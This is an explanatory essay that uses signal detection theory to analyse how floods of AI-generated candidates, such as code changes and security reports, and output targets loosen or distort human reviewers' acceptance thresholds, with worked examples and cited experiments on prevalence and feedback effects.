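# Volume Pressure and the Loosening of Human Decision Thresholds in AI-Assisted Selection

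## What is a decision threshold, and how does it differ from skill?

AI systems now put forward code changes, military targets, criminal suspects, research papers and insurance decisions faster than people can judge them. Andrew Lamb, for example, must accept or reject proposed changes to Apache DataFusion, an open-source database query engine. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) reports that the project had about 300 proposed changes open in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. One account submitted 12 in under three hours. Lamb concluded that most of the new ones came from short prompts to coding agents, probably with little human checking, and that each took far less effort to create than to review.

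A candidate is any item that awaits a yes-or-no decision. When machines make candidates easy to produce, and the people in charge ask for more approvals as a result, do reviewers start to accept on weaker evidence? If so, how many wrong acceptances follow? We can't answer the first question from the number of wrong acceptances alone, because that number also rises when reviewers get worse at telling good candidates from bad, or when the candidates themselves get worse.

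Volume pressure takes two forms. Under an output target, people must reach a set number of acceptances or actions, such as stops per shift or merged changes per week. Under workload pressure, reviewers face more cases per hour but are not required to accept more of them. Lamb's queue is an example of workload pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) describes another at a large software company, based on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses. AI can write code there faster than people can review it, and the burden on reviewers has grown.

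Pressure to meet an output target and pressure from workload can have different effects. With a fixed pool of candidates and a fixed ability to judge them, a reviewer can meet a higher output target only by accepting candidates on weaker evidence. Workload pressure doesn't require this. An overloaded reviewer may accept candidates too readily, but may also reject unclear ones, let the queue grow, or read less closely and make more wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.

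### Two bell curves and a cut-off

Signal detection theory is psychologists' standard tool for telling a lower threshold from poorer judgement. They first used it in studies of perception, where a listener might have to decide whether a faint tone had sounded. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists lie detection, hiring, jury verdicts, medical diagnosis and factory inspection among its other uses. The theory suits any task in which someone must tell two kinds of thing apart using imperfect evidence.

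Suppose that every candidate is either good or bad, and that a single number could express the reviewer's overall impression of it. Good candidates make a better impression on average, but impressions vary, so some bad code looks clean and some good code looks odd. On a graph, the impressions from bad candidates form one bell curve and those from good candidates form another, further to the right, and the two overlap.

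The reviewer also needs a cut-off, and accepts only candidates that make a better impression than the cut-off. This is the decision threshold, known in the theory as the criterion. The reviewer can then accept a good candidate, reject a good one, accept a bad one (a false positive) or reject a bad one. Two proportions are enough to describe all four outcomes. The detection rate, which psychologists call the hit rate, is the share of good candidates accepted, and the false-positive rate is the share of bad candidates accepted.

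Moving the cut-off to the left raises both rates, and moving it to the right lowers both. To accept more of the good and fewer of the bad at the same time, the reviewer needs curves that overlap less. That separation between the curves is what the theory means by skill. Its name is sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime". A second number, c, gives the position of the cut-off:

d' = z(detection rate) − z(false-positive rate)

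c = −[z(detection rate) + z(false-positive rate)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread). Half of the curve lies below its middle, so z(50%) is 0; z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d' of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell good from bad, and a d' of 2 means that the peaks of the two curves are two standard deviations apart. The distance from the cut-off to the midpoint between the peaks is c. A reviewer with a c of 0 favours neither answer, one with a positive c leans towards no, and one with a negative c leans towards yes. Loosening is a fall in c while d' stays the same.

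People can change their decision threshold without much change in skill. In *Boosts in brain signal variability track liberal shifts in decision bias*, the same participants had an average threshold (c) of 0.73 when told to avoid false alarms and −0.13 when told to focus on finding targets, while their skill (d') was similar in both conditions. Stanislaw and Todorov give a legal parallel, in which a judge's definition of reasonable doubt affects a jury's willingness to convict but not its ability to tell the guilty from the innocent.

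### Three reviewers

Suppose a careful reviewer accepts 60% of good candidates and 10.6% of bad ones. Since z(60%) = 0.25 and z(10.6%) = −1.25, d' is 0.25 + 1.25 = 1.5, and c is −(0.25 − 1.25)/2 = 0.5. The reviewer's cut-off is therefore half a standard deviation stricter than the midpoint.

If the same reviewer then loosens their threshold and accepts 74% of the good candidates and 19.5% of the bad ones, the z-values are 0.64 and −0.86, so d' is again 1.5 and c is about 0.1. The reviewer still tells good candidates from bad as well as before, but now accepts candidates on weaker evidence.

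A hurried reviewer accepts 58% of good candidates and 21% of bad ones. The z-values are 0.20 and −0.81, so d' is 1.0 and c is 0.3. The table below shows the results if each of the three reviewers judges 1,000 good and 1,000 bad candidates. The last column gives the share of accepted candidates who are bad.

| Reviewer | Good accepted | Bad accepted | d' | c | False share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
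| Careful | 600 | 106 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 15% |
| Loosened | 740 | 195 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 21% |
| Hurried | 580 | 210 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 27% |

The loosened and hurried reviewers accept almost the same number of bad candidates, roughly twice as many as the careful reviewer. A principal (the person or body that sets the task and judges the results) that counted only bad acceptances would see nearly the same failure in both. But the loosened reviewer accepts 140 more good candidates than the careful reviewer, while the hurried reviewer accepts 20 fewer.

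In the hurried case, c also fell, from 0.5 to 0.3. If d' had dropped to 1.0 with c still at 0.5, the false-positive rate would have risen to about 16%. The loss of skill therefore accounts for roughly half of the rise from 10.6% to 21%, and the lower threshold accounts for the other half.

Mixtures like this are probably common. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019) models how radiologists diagnose pneumonia. Its estimates suggest that radiologists consider a missed case worse than a wrong diagnosis, and that less skilled radiologists therefore do best to choose lower thresholds. Differences in skill can explain 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions. If all we know is that one doctor diagnoses more pneumonia than another, attributing the difference to caution could be badly wrong.

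A shift in threshold and a loss of skill need different remedies. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the usual cause is a change in the cut-off, and remedies for that would fail if the inspectors were losing sensitivity. Likewise, a reviewer whose cut-off has loosened needs a reason to return to the old one, while a reviewer who is skimming needs more time per case or better tools.

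### Why a rising approval rate proves little

The last column of the table gives the false share, which is the fraction of accepted candidates who are bad. It is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate, the fraction of bad candidates who are accepted. The yield is the fraction of accepted candidates who are good, or one minus the false share. The false share depends on the pool as well as on the reviewer. If only one candidate in five is good, the careful reviewer still has a false-positive rate of 10.6% but a false share of 41%.

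The overall approval rate is harder still to interpret. With the base rate standing for the share of good candidates in the pool before review, it works out as

approval rate = base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

The approval rate therefore depends on three unknowns, which are the reviewer's skill, the cut-off and the share of good candidates. When half the candidates are good, the careful reviewer approves 35% and the loosened reviewer 47%. If the coding tools improve until 73% of candidates are good, the careful reviewer also approves 47%, with the same skill and cut-off. The false share then falls to 6%, whereas loosening would have raised it to 21%. Nobody could distinguish these two situations using approval rates alone.

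In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes from AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Yu and colleagues could not rule out that reviewers approved more because the code had improved, since the agents' makers updated them during the year and the study had no direct measure of code quality.

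### A warning about signs

The formulas above count accepting as the "yes", so a lower c means a greater readiness to accept. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses the same convention, so a negative c there means a tendency to take the AI's advice. Studies of AI oversight often treat the error as the signal instead, and reporting or rejecting it as the "yes". For example, *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) defines response bias as the tendency to report errors. Under that convention, d' stays the same, c changes sign, and a "false alarm" is the rejection of a good candidate.

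*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models, with no human reviewers, on checking recommendations that were either correct or contained a planted error. Some recommendations came with a detailed account of how the assistant had supposedly verified them. Where the evidence carried no label linking it to a particular option, the longest accounts moved c from −0.94 to −1.58. Because "yes" here meant rejecting a recommendation, this shift made the models stricter, and the share of correct recommendations that they rejected rose from 39% to 60%. A reader who took "yes" to mean accepting would mistake the shift for a large loosening. Accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70 although d' did not fall (it was 2.4 without an account and 2.7 with the longest), which shows why accuracy is a poor guide to skill.

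### Where real review departs from the theory

To calculate d' and c, someone has to know which candidates were good. Experimenters can arrange this by fixing the answer in advance, as Benk and Miller (2026) did in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* when they asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Outside the laboratory, the truth often comes out only for some cases, and the decision itself determines which. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes this problem in medicine, where it is called verification bias. Estimates of a test's accuracy can go wrong when doctors establish the true diagnosis only for patients they selected for further testing. In code review, a fault in a merged change may show up in use, but a rejected change never runs. A principal can then estimate the false share, but the detection rate and the false-positive rate also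 depend on the truth about the rejected candidates, so someone would have to go back and check a sample of them.

A developer's acceptance of a change also doesn't establish that the change is good. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that developers merged 73.5% of the AI-generated changes it examined. Many of the merged changes introduced new warnings from Pylint, a program that checks Python code for problems, and often removed old warnings too. The theory requires each change to be classified as good or bad, but it is not obvious how to classify a change that does both.

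The theory also puts all the evidence on one scale. Lamb complains about AI-written code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or a problem that nobody has, which suggests at least two scales. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), projects accepted 83.8% of changes written with AI agents and 91.0% of those written by people. Most rejections had to do with the project's circumstances, such as another developer having already made the change, or the change being too large. Such rejections carry little information about how much evidence of quality the reviewer requires. If duplicate submissions become more common, the approval rate will fall even if reviewers keep the same thresholds.

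The formula for d' measures skill alone only if both curves are normal (bell-shaped) and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal width particularly suspect, and testing it requires graded ratings from reviewers, not just yes-or-no decisions. If the widths differ, d' changes when the cut-off moves, so loosening the cut-off alone can look like a change in skill.

The other problem matters directly for machine-made candidates. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* explains that the method locates the cut-off only relative to the curves, so a cut-off that moves left and curves that move right produce identical data. Suppose AI tools make all candidates, good and bad, look more polished by the same amount, shifting both curves to the right by about 0.4 standard deviations. If the careful reviewer's cut-off stays put, that reviewer will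 accept 74% of the good candidates and 19.5% of the bad, exactly the same rates as the loosened reviewer. The careful reviewer still requires as strong an impression as before, but that impression is now a worse guide to quality.

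## What does a demand for more acceptances do to the error count?

The number of candidates that a reviewer accepts is the approval rate multiplied by the size of the pool. If the pool holds N candidates and a share p of them is good (the base rate), then

accepts = N × [p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate]

A principal that demands 250 acceptances fixes the left side of this equation. The right side can reach 250 if the pool grows, the pool improves, or the reviewer says yes more often. The number of wrong acceptances depends heavily on which of these happens.

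The careful reviewer from the previous section has a d' (the distance between the curves for bad and good candidates) of 1.5. If we now place the average bad candidate at 0, the average good candidate is at 1.5 and the reviewer's cut-off is at 1.25. As before, this reviewer accepts 60% of good candidates and 10.6% of bad ones.

### More candidates, and worse ones

The reviewer accepts about 18 good candidates and 7 bad ones from a pool of 100 that includes 30 good ones, so 29% of the acceptances are false. Suppose AI tools raise the pool to 1,000 and 30% are still good. At the same threshold, the reviewer accepts about 254 candidates, which meets a target of 250, and the false share is still 29%.

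But candidates that take almost no effort to produce may also be worse. If only 10% of the 1,000 are good, the same reviewer with the same cut-off accepts about 155, and 61% of those are false. To accept 250, the reviewer must lower the cut-off to about 0.86. The acceptance rates then match those of the loosened reviewer in the previous section, and the false share rises to 70%. If the pressure also cuts d' to 1.0, as for the hurried reviewer, the false share is 77%.

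| Situation | Candidates | Share good | d' | Cut-off | Good accepted | Bad accepted | False share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small pool | 100 | 30% | 1.5 | 1.25 | 18 | 7 | 29% |
| Large pool | 1,000 | 30% | 1.5 | 1.25 | 180 | 74 | 29% |
| Large, poor pool | 1,000 | 10% | 1.5 | 1.25 | 60 | 95 | 61% |
| Poor pool, target of 250 | 1,000 | 10% | 1.5 | 0.86 | 74 | 176 | 70% |
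| Poor pool, target of 250, less skill | 1,000 | 10% | 1.0 | 0.80 | 58 | 192 | 77% |
| Poor pool, fewest total errors | 1,000 | 10% | 1.5 | 2.21 | 24 | 12 | 34% |

The worse pool raises the false share from 29% to 61% but adds only 21 bad acceptances, because its main effect is to remove good ones. Loosening the threshold raises the false share by only nine more points, to 70%, but adds 81 bad acceptances. The reviewer makes 95 extra acceptances to meet the target, and only 14 of them are good. A principal should consider the 85% false share among these extra acceptances before raising a target, because the overall 70% doesn't show it.

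Harm can increase even when the error rate stays constant or falls. The bad acceptances rose from 7 to 74 when the pool grew tenfold, although the reviewer had not changed. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an agency receives three times as many applications while better screening halves its error rate, and harmful approvals still rise by half.

Quality doesn't always fall as volume rises. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, an open-source data transfer tool whose maintainers judge reports of possible security flaws. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that, as of early July 2025, only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine, well below earlier years. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April 2026 almost every report involved AI and reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, but the confirmed share had recovered to 15–16%.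 Between those dates, curl had ended its cash rewards for reports, which may have put off some of the worst submitters. The confirmed share is only a stand-in for the base rate, because it depends on the team's own judgement. If we take it at face value, a reviewer with the careful reviewer's acceptance rates would have had a false share of 77% in the first period and about 49% in the second.

To keep the false share at 29% in the poor pool, the reviewer needs a lower false-positive rate. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, derive a formula for the tolerable rate from a model of AI systems that generate candidates, check them and retrain on the ones they accept. As such a system uses up the easy discoveries, new valid candidates become rarer, and the false-positive rate it can tolerate shrinks in proportion. In our example, the formula implies that a reviewer who still accepts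 60% of good candidates must cut the false-positive rate from 10.6% to 2.7%, which takes a d' of about 2.2. A reviewer whose d' stays at 1.5 could get back to a 29% false share by raising the cut-off to about 2.4, but would then accept only 27 candidates and miss 81 of the 100 good ones.

### The best cut-off moves the other way

Signal detection theory also gives the cut-off that a reviewer should use, once someone has put a price on the errors. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, present the formula, which dates from 1954. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a given impression is if the candidate is good than if it is bad. The reviewer should accept a candidate when this ratio exceeds

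optimal likelihood ratio = (1 − p)/p × (net cost of a false positive)/(net cost of a miss)

The net harm of a false positive is how much worse the result is when the reviewer accepts a bad candidate than when the reviewer rejects it. The net harm of a miss is how much worse the result is when the reviewer rejects a good candidate than when the reviewer accepts it. If the two bell curves are equally wide, the optimal cut-off on our scale is d'/2 + ln(optimal likelihood ratio)/d', where ln is the natural logarithm.

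Suppose the two errors are equally bad. When 30% of candidates are good, the optimal likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, and the best cut-off is 0.75 + 0.85/1.5, or about 1.31. The careful reviewer's 1.25 is close to that. When 10% are good, the ratio is 9 and the best cut-off is 0.75 + 2.20/1.5, or about 2.21, so the reviewer should accept only about 36 candidates. To reach the target of 250, the reviewer has to use a much looser cut-off when the poorer pool makes a much stricter one optimal.

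*Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) gives the expected value of any cut-off as the sum of the four possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability and its payoff. If misses and false positives are equally bad, the cut-off with the highest expected value is the one that produces the fewest errors in total. In the poor pool, a cut-off of 2.21 produces 88 errors, made up of 76 misses and 12 false positives. The unchanged cut-off of 1.25 produces 135 errors, and meeting the target of 250 acceptances produces 202. Rejecting all 1,000 candidates unread would produce 100 errors, all of them misses, so meeting the target is about twice as bad as accepting no one when both kinds of error count equally.

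The optimal cut-off can vary enormously between real pools. Swets and colleagues describe HIV blood tests whose manufacturers chose a fixed threshold. Clinics and blood banks used the tests, without changing the thresholds, on groups in which the estimated number of infected people ranged from 30 per 100,000 (low-risk blood donors) to 45,000 per 100,000 (visitors to methadone clinics). If a given error did the same harm in every group, the optimal likelihood ratio would range from about 3,000 for the blood donors to nearly 1 for the clinic visitors. The next section covers experiments on whether people do any better when they set their own thresholds.

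### When does a target force loosening?

A reviewer has to loosen the cut-off when the target exceeds the number of candidates they would accept at the current one. That number is 254 in the good pool of 1,000 and 155 in the poor pool. A principal could get 250 acceptances from a poor pool without loosening the cut-off by supplying about 1,600 candidates, but 61% of the acceptances would be false.

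Some targets can't be met without accepting bad candidates, however skilled the reviewer is. The poor pool contains only 100 good candidates, so even a reviewer who judged quality perfectly would have to accept 150 bad ones to reach 250, a false share of 60%. More training or better tools could lower the false share from 70% to 60% at best. Reducing it further would require a lower target or better candidates.

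The other limit is the capacity to judge. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) models a workplace where machines can do a fixed share of the checking at any volume and people have to do the rest. If machines can do 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. If the number of candidates doubles, people have time for only a quarter of the rest, and the checked share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40%. The model covers only how much gets checked, not errors in the unchecked part.

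A shortage of time can make most acceptances false even when the pool contains more than enough good candidates. The good pool of 1,000 has 300 good candidates, and the target is 250 acceptances. Suppose the reviewer has time to read only 400 candidates. At the usual cut-off, the reviewer would accept 101 of them. Accepting 250 of the 400 would require lowering the cut-off to about 0.02, which would let in nearly half of the bad candidates and make 55% of the acceptances false. If the reviewer instead kept the usual cut-off and accepted 149 unread candidates to reach the target, 53% of the acceptances would be false.

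A team without an output target can stop taking submissions when it runs out of time, but a reviewer with a weekly number to reach can't. Stenberg wrote in 2025 that each security report to curl occupied three or four of the seven people on its security team for half an hour to three hours each. In July 2026 the maintainers stopped taking vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while, though at the end of the month it was too early to know whether attackers had gained from it.

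When candidates are easy to generate, the principal can either accept more of them or keep the target fixed and get better ones. Suppose the good pool grows from 100 to 1,000 but the principal still wants only 25 acceptances. The reviewer can then raise the cut-off to about 2.9, and the false share falls from 29% to about 5%. The 5% figure depends on the far tails of the bell curves, where real candidates may not follow the theory, but the direction of the change is clear enough.

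### The Taylor-Russell tables

In 1939, the personnel psychologists H. C. Taylor and J. Russell published tables for estimating what share of new hires will be satisfactory. *Chapter 6 Tests, Decisions and Outcomes* explains that the estimate depends on the base rate of satisfactory applicants, the selection ratio (the share of applicants hired) and the validity of the test, meaning the correlation between test scores and later performance. Validity corresponds to d', and the selection ratio is the output target divided by the number of candidates, so a target of 250 from a pool of 1,000 gives a selection ratio of 0.25.

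Waller, who wrote software for the Taylor-Russell model, uses "sensitivity" to mean the detection rate, whereas in signal detection theory it means d'. Waller calls the yield "positive predictive value".

The same logic appears in data on real applicants who took the HAM-Nat, a science test for admission to medical school. *Dimensionality and predictive validity of the HAM-Nat* estimated the percentage of students who would be successful after two years if the school admitted different shares of applicants. Using the test's raw scores, it estimated a success rate of 84.6% if the school admitted the top quarter, 81.6% for the top half, 75.4% for the top three-quarters and 70.1% for everyone.

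These averages fall slowly, which could obscure how often the additional students fail. We can calculate that the failure rate is 15% in the top quarter of applicants, 21% in the second, 37% in the third and 46% in the last. If a school went from admitting half of the applicants to admitting three-quarters, its overall failure rate would rise by about six points, but more than a third of the additional students would fail. With a base success rate of 70%, even the last quarter contains more successes than failures. In a pool where only 10% are good, a much larger share of the extra acceptances would be failures.

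It matters that Taylor and Russell held the standard for "satisfactory" fixed. In *Assessing quality of selection procedures*, a study of grant review and similar procedures, Bartoš and Martinková (2022) instead define the good applicants as the best k, where k is the number selected. This is useful when nobody can say what counts as satisfactory, and it lets them estimate errors from just the agreement between raters and the share selected. But it would be a poor way to judge an output target, because if the funder doubles the number of grants, the number of applicants who count as good doubles too, and if it funds everyone, the error rate is zero by definition. Their "false positive rate" corresponds to the false share.

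### When accepting more is right

A lower threshold can be the right choice. For any cut-off, the formula for the optimal likelihood ratio also gives the relative harm of the two errors that would justify it. In the poor pool, the cut-off of 0.86 is optimal if missing a good candidate is about 7.7 times as bad as accepting a bad one. A principal that demands 250 acceptances is acting as if this were true, whether or not anyone has considered it. It may well be true in a search for security holes or tumours.

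In a breast-screening example from Swets and colleagues, a radiologist who calls for further tests when the probability of cancer exceeds 5% catches 80% of cancers and raises a false alarm for 20% of healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% catches 95% of cancers but raises a false alarm for 50% of healthy women. If 1% of the women have cancer, then among 10,000 women the lower threshold finds 15 more cancers and sends 2,970 more healthy women for tests. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the tests involve. Swets and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have become more lenient after needle biopsies replaced more invasive ones, because a false alarm then did less harm.

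Later checks that take little effort have the same effect in other fields. Suppose that a bad candidate does 10 units of damage if it gets through, and a good one brings 10 units of benefit. A second check takes effort worth 0.3 units per accepted candidate, catches 90% of the bad ones and never rejects a good one. Wrongly accepting a candidate at the first stage then means an average loss of 1.3 units (0.3 for the check plus a 10% chance of 10 units of damage), and missing a good one means a loss of 9.7 (the 10 units of benefit minus 0.3 for the check). In the poor pool, the best first cut-off is about 0.87, and the reviewer should accept about 245 candidates, almost exactly the number that looked so harmful before. After the second check, 73 good candidates and 17 bad ones remain, a false share of 19%. The strict reviewer with no second check accepted only 24 good ones and had a false share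 of 34%.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) applies this idea with an AI system as the lenient first stage and human experts as the second. The system, OSVERIFY, looks for errors in proposed solutions and may reject at most 5% of valid ones. It cut the number of invalid candidates needing review by 52% on one set of mathematics problems and 34% on another, and a specially trained version cut it by 83% and 41%. If a filter with the 52% figure worked equally well on our poor pool, it would pass on 95 good candidates and 432 bad ones. The careful reviewer would have about half as much to read, and the false share would drop from 61% to 45%, provided the filter and the reviewer didn't tend to make the same mistakes.

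The case for leniency weakens when good candidates are very rare. Missing a crack in an aircraft wing can kill a planeload of people, while a false alarm costs money and causes inconvenience, so this favours a low threshold. But Swets and colleagues point out that cracks are so rare that even moderate or strict thresholds tend to produce an unworkable number of false alarms. A second test may not be enough either. They cite a 1991 estimate for a company that screened its employees for HIV, where about 3 in 1,000 were infected. By that estimate, six out of seven employees who tested positive on both the screening test and the more expensive confirmatory test did not have the virus.

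## Do people move their thresholds when rewards, rarity or time change?

A reviewer should become stricter when good candidates get rarer, and more lenient when missing one does more harm. Psychologists test whether people adjust this way by changing the reward for a correct answer, the share of cases where "yes" is correct (the base rate), or the time available. Rewards and base rates have been the usual tools since David Green and John Swets set out signal detection theory in a 1966 textbook.

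### Rewards have less effect than odds

Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, asked 319 online participants which of two squares held more dots. One square had 100 dots and the other 85, and both vanished after 0.3 seconds. In some trials, a cue told people that one side was three times as likely as the other to be correct. In other trials, both sides were equally likely, but a correct answer on one side earned three points instead of one. Wrong answers earned nothing. To earn the most points, a participant should have moved the cut-off equally far in both cases, by ln(3)/d' from neutral.

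People moved their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough. With the cue about odds, the median threshold was 0.55 to 0.75 from neutral, about three-quarters of the way to the best position (0.76 to 0.95). With the cue about rewards, it was 0.19 to 0.30 from neutral, about a third of the way to the best position (0.67 to 0.74).

The cue overstated the odds, because the favoured side was correct in 66% of trials, not 75%. At the true odds, the best cut-off was only about 0.5 from neutral, and people moved theirs slightly too far. They received no feedback, and their cut-offs were the same in both halves of the experiment, so they seem to have relied on the cue rather than on experience. A reviewer who hears that a new tool is very accurate might likewise loosen the cut-off further than the tool's record justifies.

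When good candidates are rare, a reviewer who raises the cut-off too little can end up with a larger share of bad ones among those accepted. In the previous section's poor pool, 10% of 1,000 candidates are good. If accepting a bad candidate does as much harm as rejecting a good one, the best cut-off is 1.46 standard deviations above the midpoint between the two curves. A reviewer who knew the base rate but moved the cut-off only three-quarters of that distance would accept 36 good candidates and 29 bad ones, so 44% of the acceptances would be false, compared with 34% at the best cut-off.

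Measured skill also dropped when people moved their cut-off away from neutral, and it dropped more with the odds cue than with the reward cue. In the model that Zheng and colleagues fitted, a shifted cut-off varies from trial to trial, which lowers measured skill. So a reviewer under pressure to use an unfamiliar cut-off may look less skilled even if they perceive the evidence just as well as before.

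People also learn a cut-off from the feedback they get. In recognition memory experiments, participants study some items and later say whether each item in a test is old or new. Their cut-off is how familiar an item must feel before they call it old. *Striatal prediction errors support dynamic control of declarative memory decisions* reports that when experimenters give positive feedback after some wrong "old" answers, people call items old on weaker evidence. Something similar could happen to a reviewer whose manager celebrates each merged change before anyone knows whether it works.

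### Rare targets make searchers say no

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The tasks ranged from searching for a letter T among Ls to simulated baggage screening and searching medical images. Rare targets made people much more willing to answer "no target", with an average shift in c of 1.8 standard deviations. There was no consistent change in d' (0.13 standard deviations, with a margin of error that includes zero). The true shift in c may be smaller. Smaller studies reported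 larger shifts, which can happen when weak results go unpublished, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons were left out because of missing data. But it would take a great deal of missing evidence to reverse the direction of the shift.

A searcher needs one threshold for what counts as a target and another for when to stop looking. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they call something a target, and they give up sooner when they find nothing.

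Whether rarity makes people looser or stricter depends on what they are looking for. Baggage screeners look for weapons and code reviewers often look for faults, so for them finding nothing means accepting. If faulty changes become rare, the low-prevalence effect makes such a reviewer looser. When an analyst searches a long list of names for genuine suspects, the target is the good candidate, so rarity makes the analyst stricter. In both cases, the formula for the optimal threshold also recommends shifting toward the more common answer if the two errors are equally harmful. The shift is a problem in baggage screening because a missed bomb is much worse than a needless search.

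### Rare categories can also widen

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found a shift in the opposite direction. They showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, and those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students for whom the share stayed at 50% didn't change how they judged the dots.

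The effect was hard to suppress. It appeared even when the experimenters told students in advance that blue dots would become less common, and even when the drop was sudden. In another version, the experimenters told some students to answer consistently, and told others the same thing but added that the five most consistent people would each win $10. The instruction alone did not reduce the shift, and adding the bonus made it smaller but did not remove it.

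In the last of the seven studies, which looks most like professional review, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. For half of the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and those students then rejected more of the ambiguous proposals. They became stricter because the category that became rare was unethical proposals.

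A flood of poor machine-made candidates would instead make good candidates rare. Levari and colleagues tested a rise in prevalence only with dots, in a study of 22 students. Those who saw the share of blue dots rise from 6% to 50% came to call fewer borderline dots blue. If the same is true of proposals, a board that receives more and more bad ones would come to see fewer borderline proposals as bad and would approve more of them, even without an output target.

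### Feedback decides the direction

People say yes less often when weapons are rare, but more often when blue dots are rare. One possible reason is that people in many search experiments learned after each answer whether they were right, while people in the dot experiments did not.

Suppose someone with a d' of 1.5 uses a neutral cut-off. When half of the items are targets, they say yes half of the time, and their errors are split evenly between misses and false alarms. When only 10% are targets and the cut-off doesn't change, they say yes to 28% of items, and nine out of ten of their errors are false alarms. If they get feedback, they notice all the false alarms and say yes less often. Without feedback, they see only that they are saying yes much less than before, so they may worry that they are missing targets and start to say yes more often.

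Lyu, Levari and colleagues tested this explanation in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021) by giving 51 people the dot task both with and without feedback. In each condition, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after 200 trials. People became less willing to call a dot blue when they got feedback and more willing when they didn't. Their d' hardly changed.

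Applied to review, these results suggest four possibilities.

| What becomes rare | Reviewer quickly learns the truth | Reviewer gets no feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good candidates | Stricter | Looser, or no change |
| Bad candidates | Looser | Stricter, or no change |

The "no change" entries are there because category widening has been less reliable than the low-prevalence effect. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found both effects in a search for a T among Ls. At 20% prevalence compared with 80%, the 106 people who received feedback missed more targets, while the 98 who received none raised more false alarms. Some other tests without feedback have found little or no widening. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) reviews three experiments in which people judged whether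 two photographs showed the same face. The first kind of result, a clear widening, appeared in one experiment, while another found a small widening and the third found no significant change. In *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, people widened their idea of mental illness as severe symptoms became rarer, but the effect was small.

People seem to widen a category most reliably when it has no clear boundary, as with "blue" or "unethical". If so, "this change is worth having" should be easier to stretch than "this change passes the tests".

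Most professional reviewers don't get the feedback that these experiments provide. *When experience does not promote expertise*, which tested security professionals on fake identity documents, points out that trial-by-trial feedback is impossible in real screening, because nobody would need the screener if the right answer were already known. Feedback in review is also lopsided. Developers may hear when a change they approved breaks something, but they will rarely hear that a change they rejected was good, which should make them stricter. In a mammography experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, the feedback was skewed the other way. Summaries that exaggerated how many cancers people had missed made them too ready to report cancer, even though cancers were rare. A principal who complains only about missed opportunities could loosen thresholds in the same way, even without naming a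 number.

Without feedback, people may also keep the threshold they learned earlier. In the blood-cell experiment by Lyu and colleagues, beginners decided whether white blood cells were blasts, which are abnormal cells that often indicate leukaemia. Some had first practised with feedback while blasts were rare. When they then judged a new batch without feedback, in which half of the cells were blasts, they kept a strict threshold, with an average c of 0.89, and showed no sign of adjusting it over the 120 cells. Beginners who had not done the feedback round had a c of 0.04 on the same kind of batch.

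The carry-over can also work in the other direction. Lyu and colleagues cite *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large experiment on skin lesions in which a round of feedback with common targets made people more lenient in the next round. Reviewers who learned their standards when most candidates were good may therefore stay lenient as the pool gets worse. This isn't loosening, because the cut-off hasn't moved, but in the previous section's example an unchanged cut-off in the poor pool led to a false share of 61%.

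### How haste differs from bias

The drift-diffusion model accounts for how long a decision takes, which signal detection theory does not. It treats a decision as a running total of evidence that moves up and down until it hits one of two boundaries. *Sequential sampling models with variable boundaries and non-normal noise* describes the standard version, which we can apply to a reviewer as follows.

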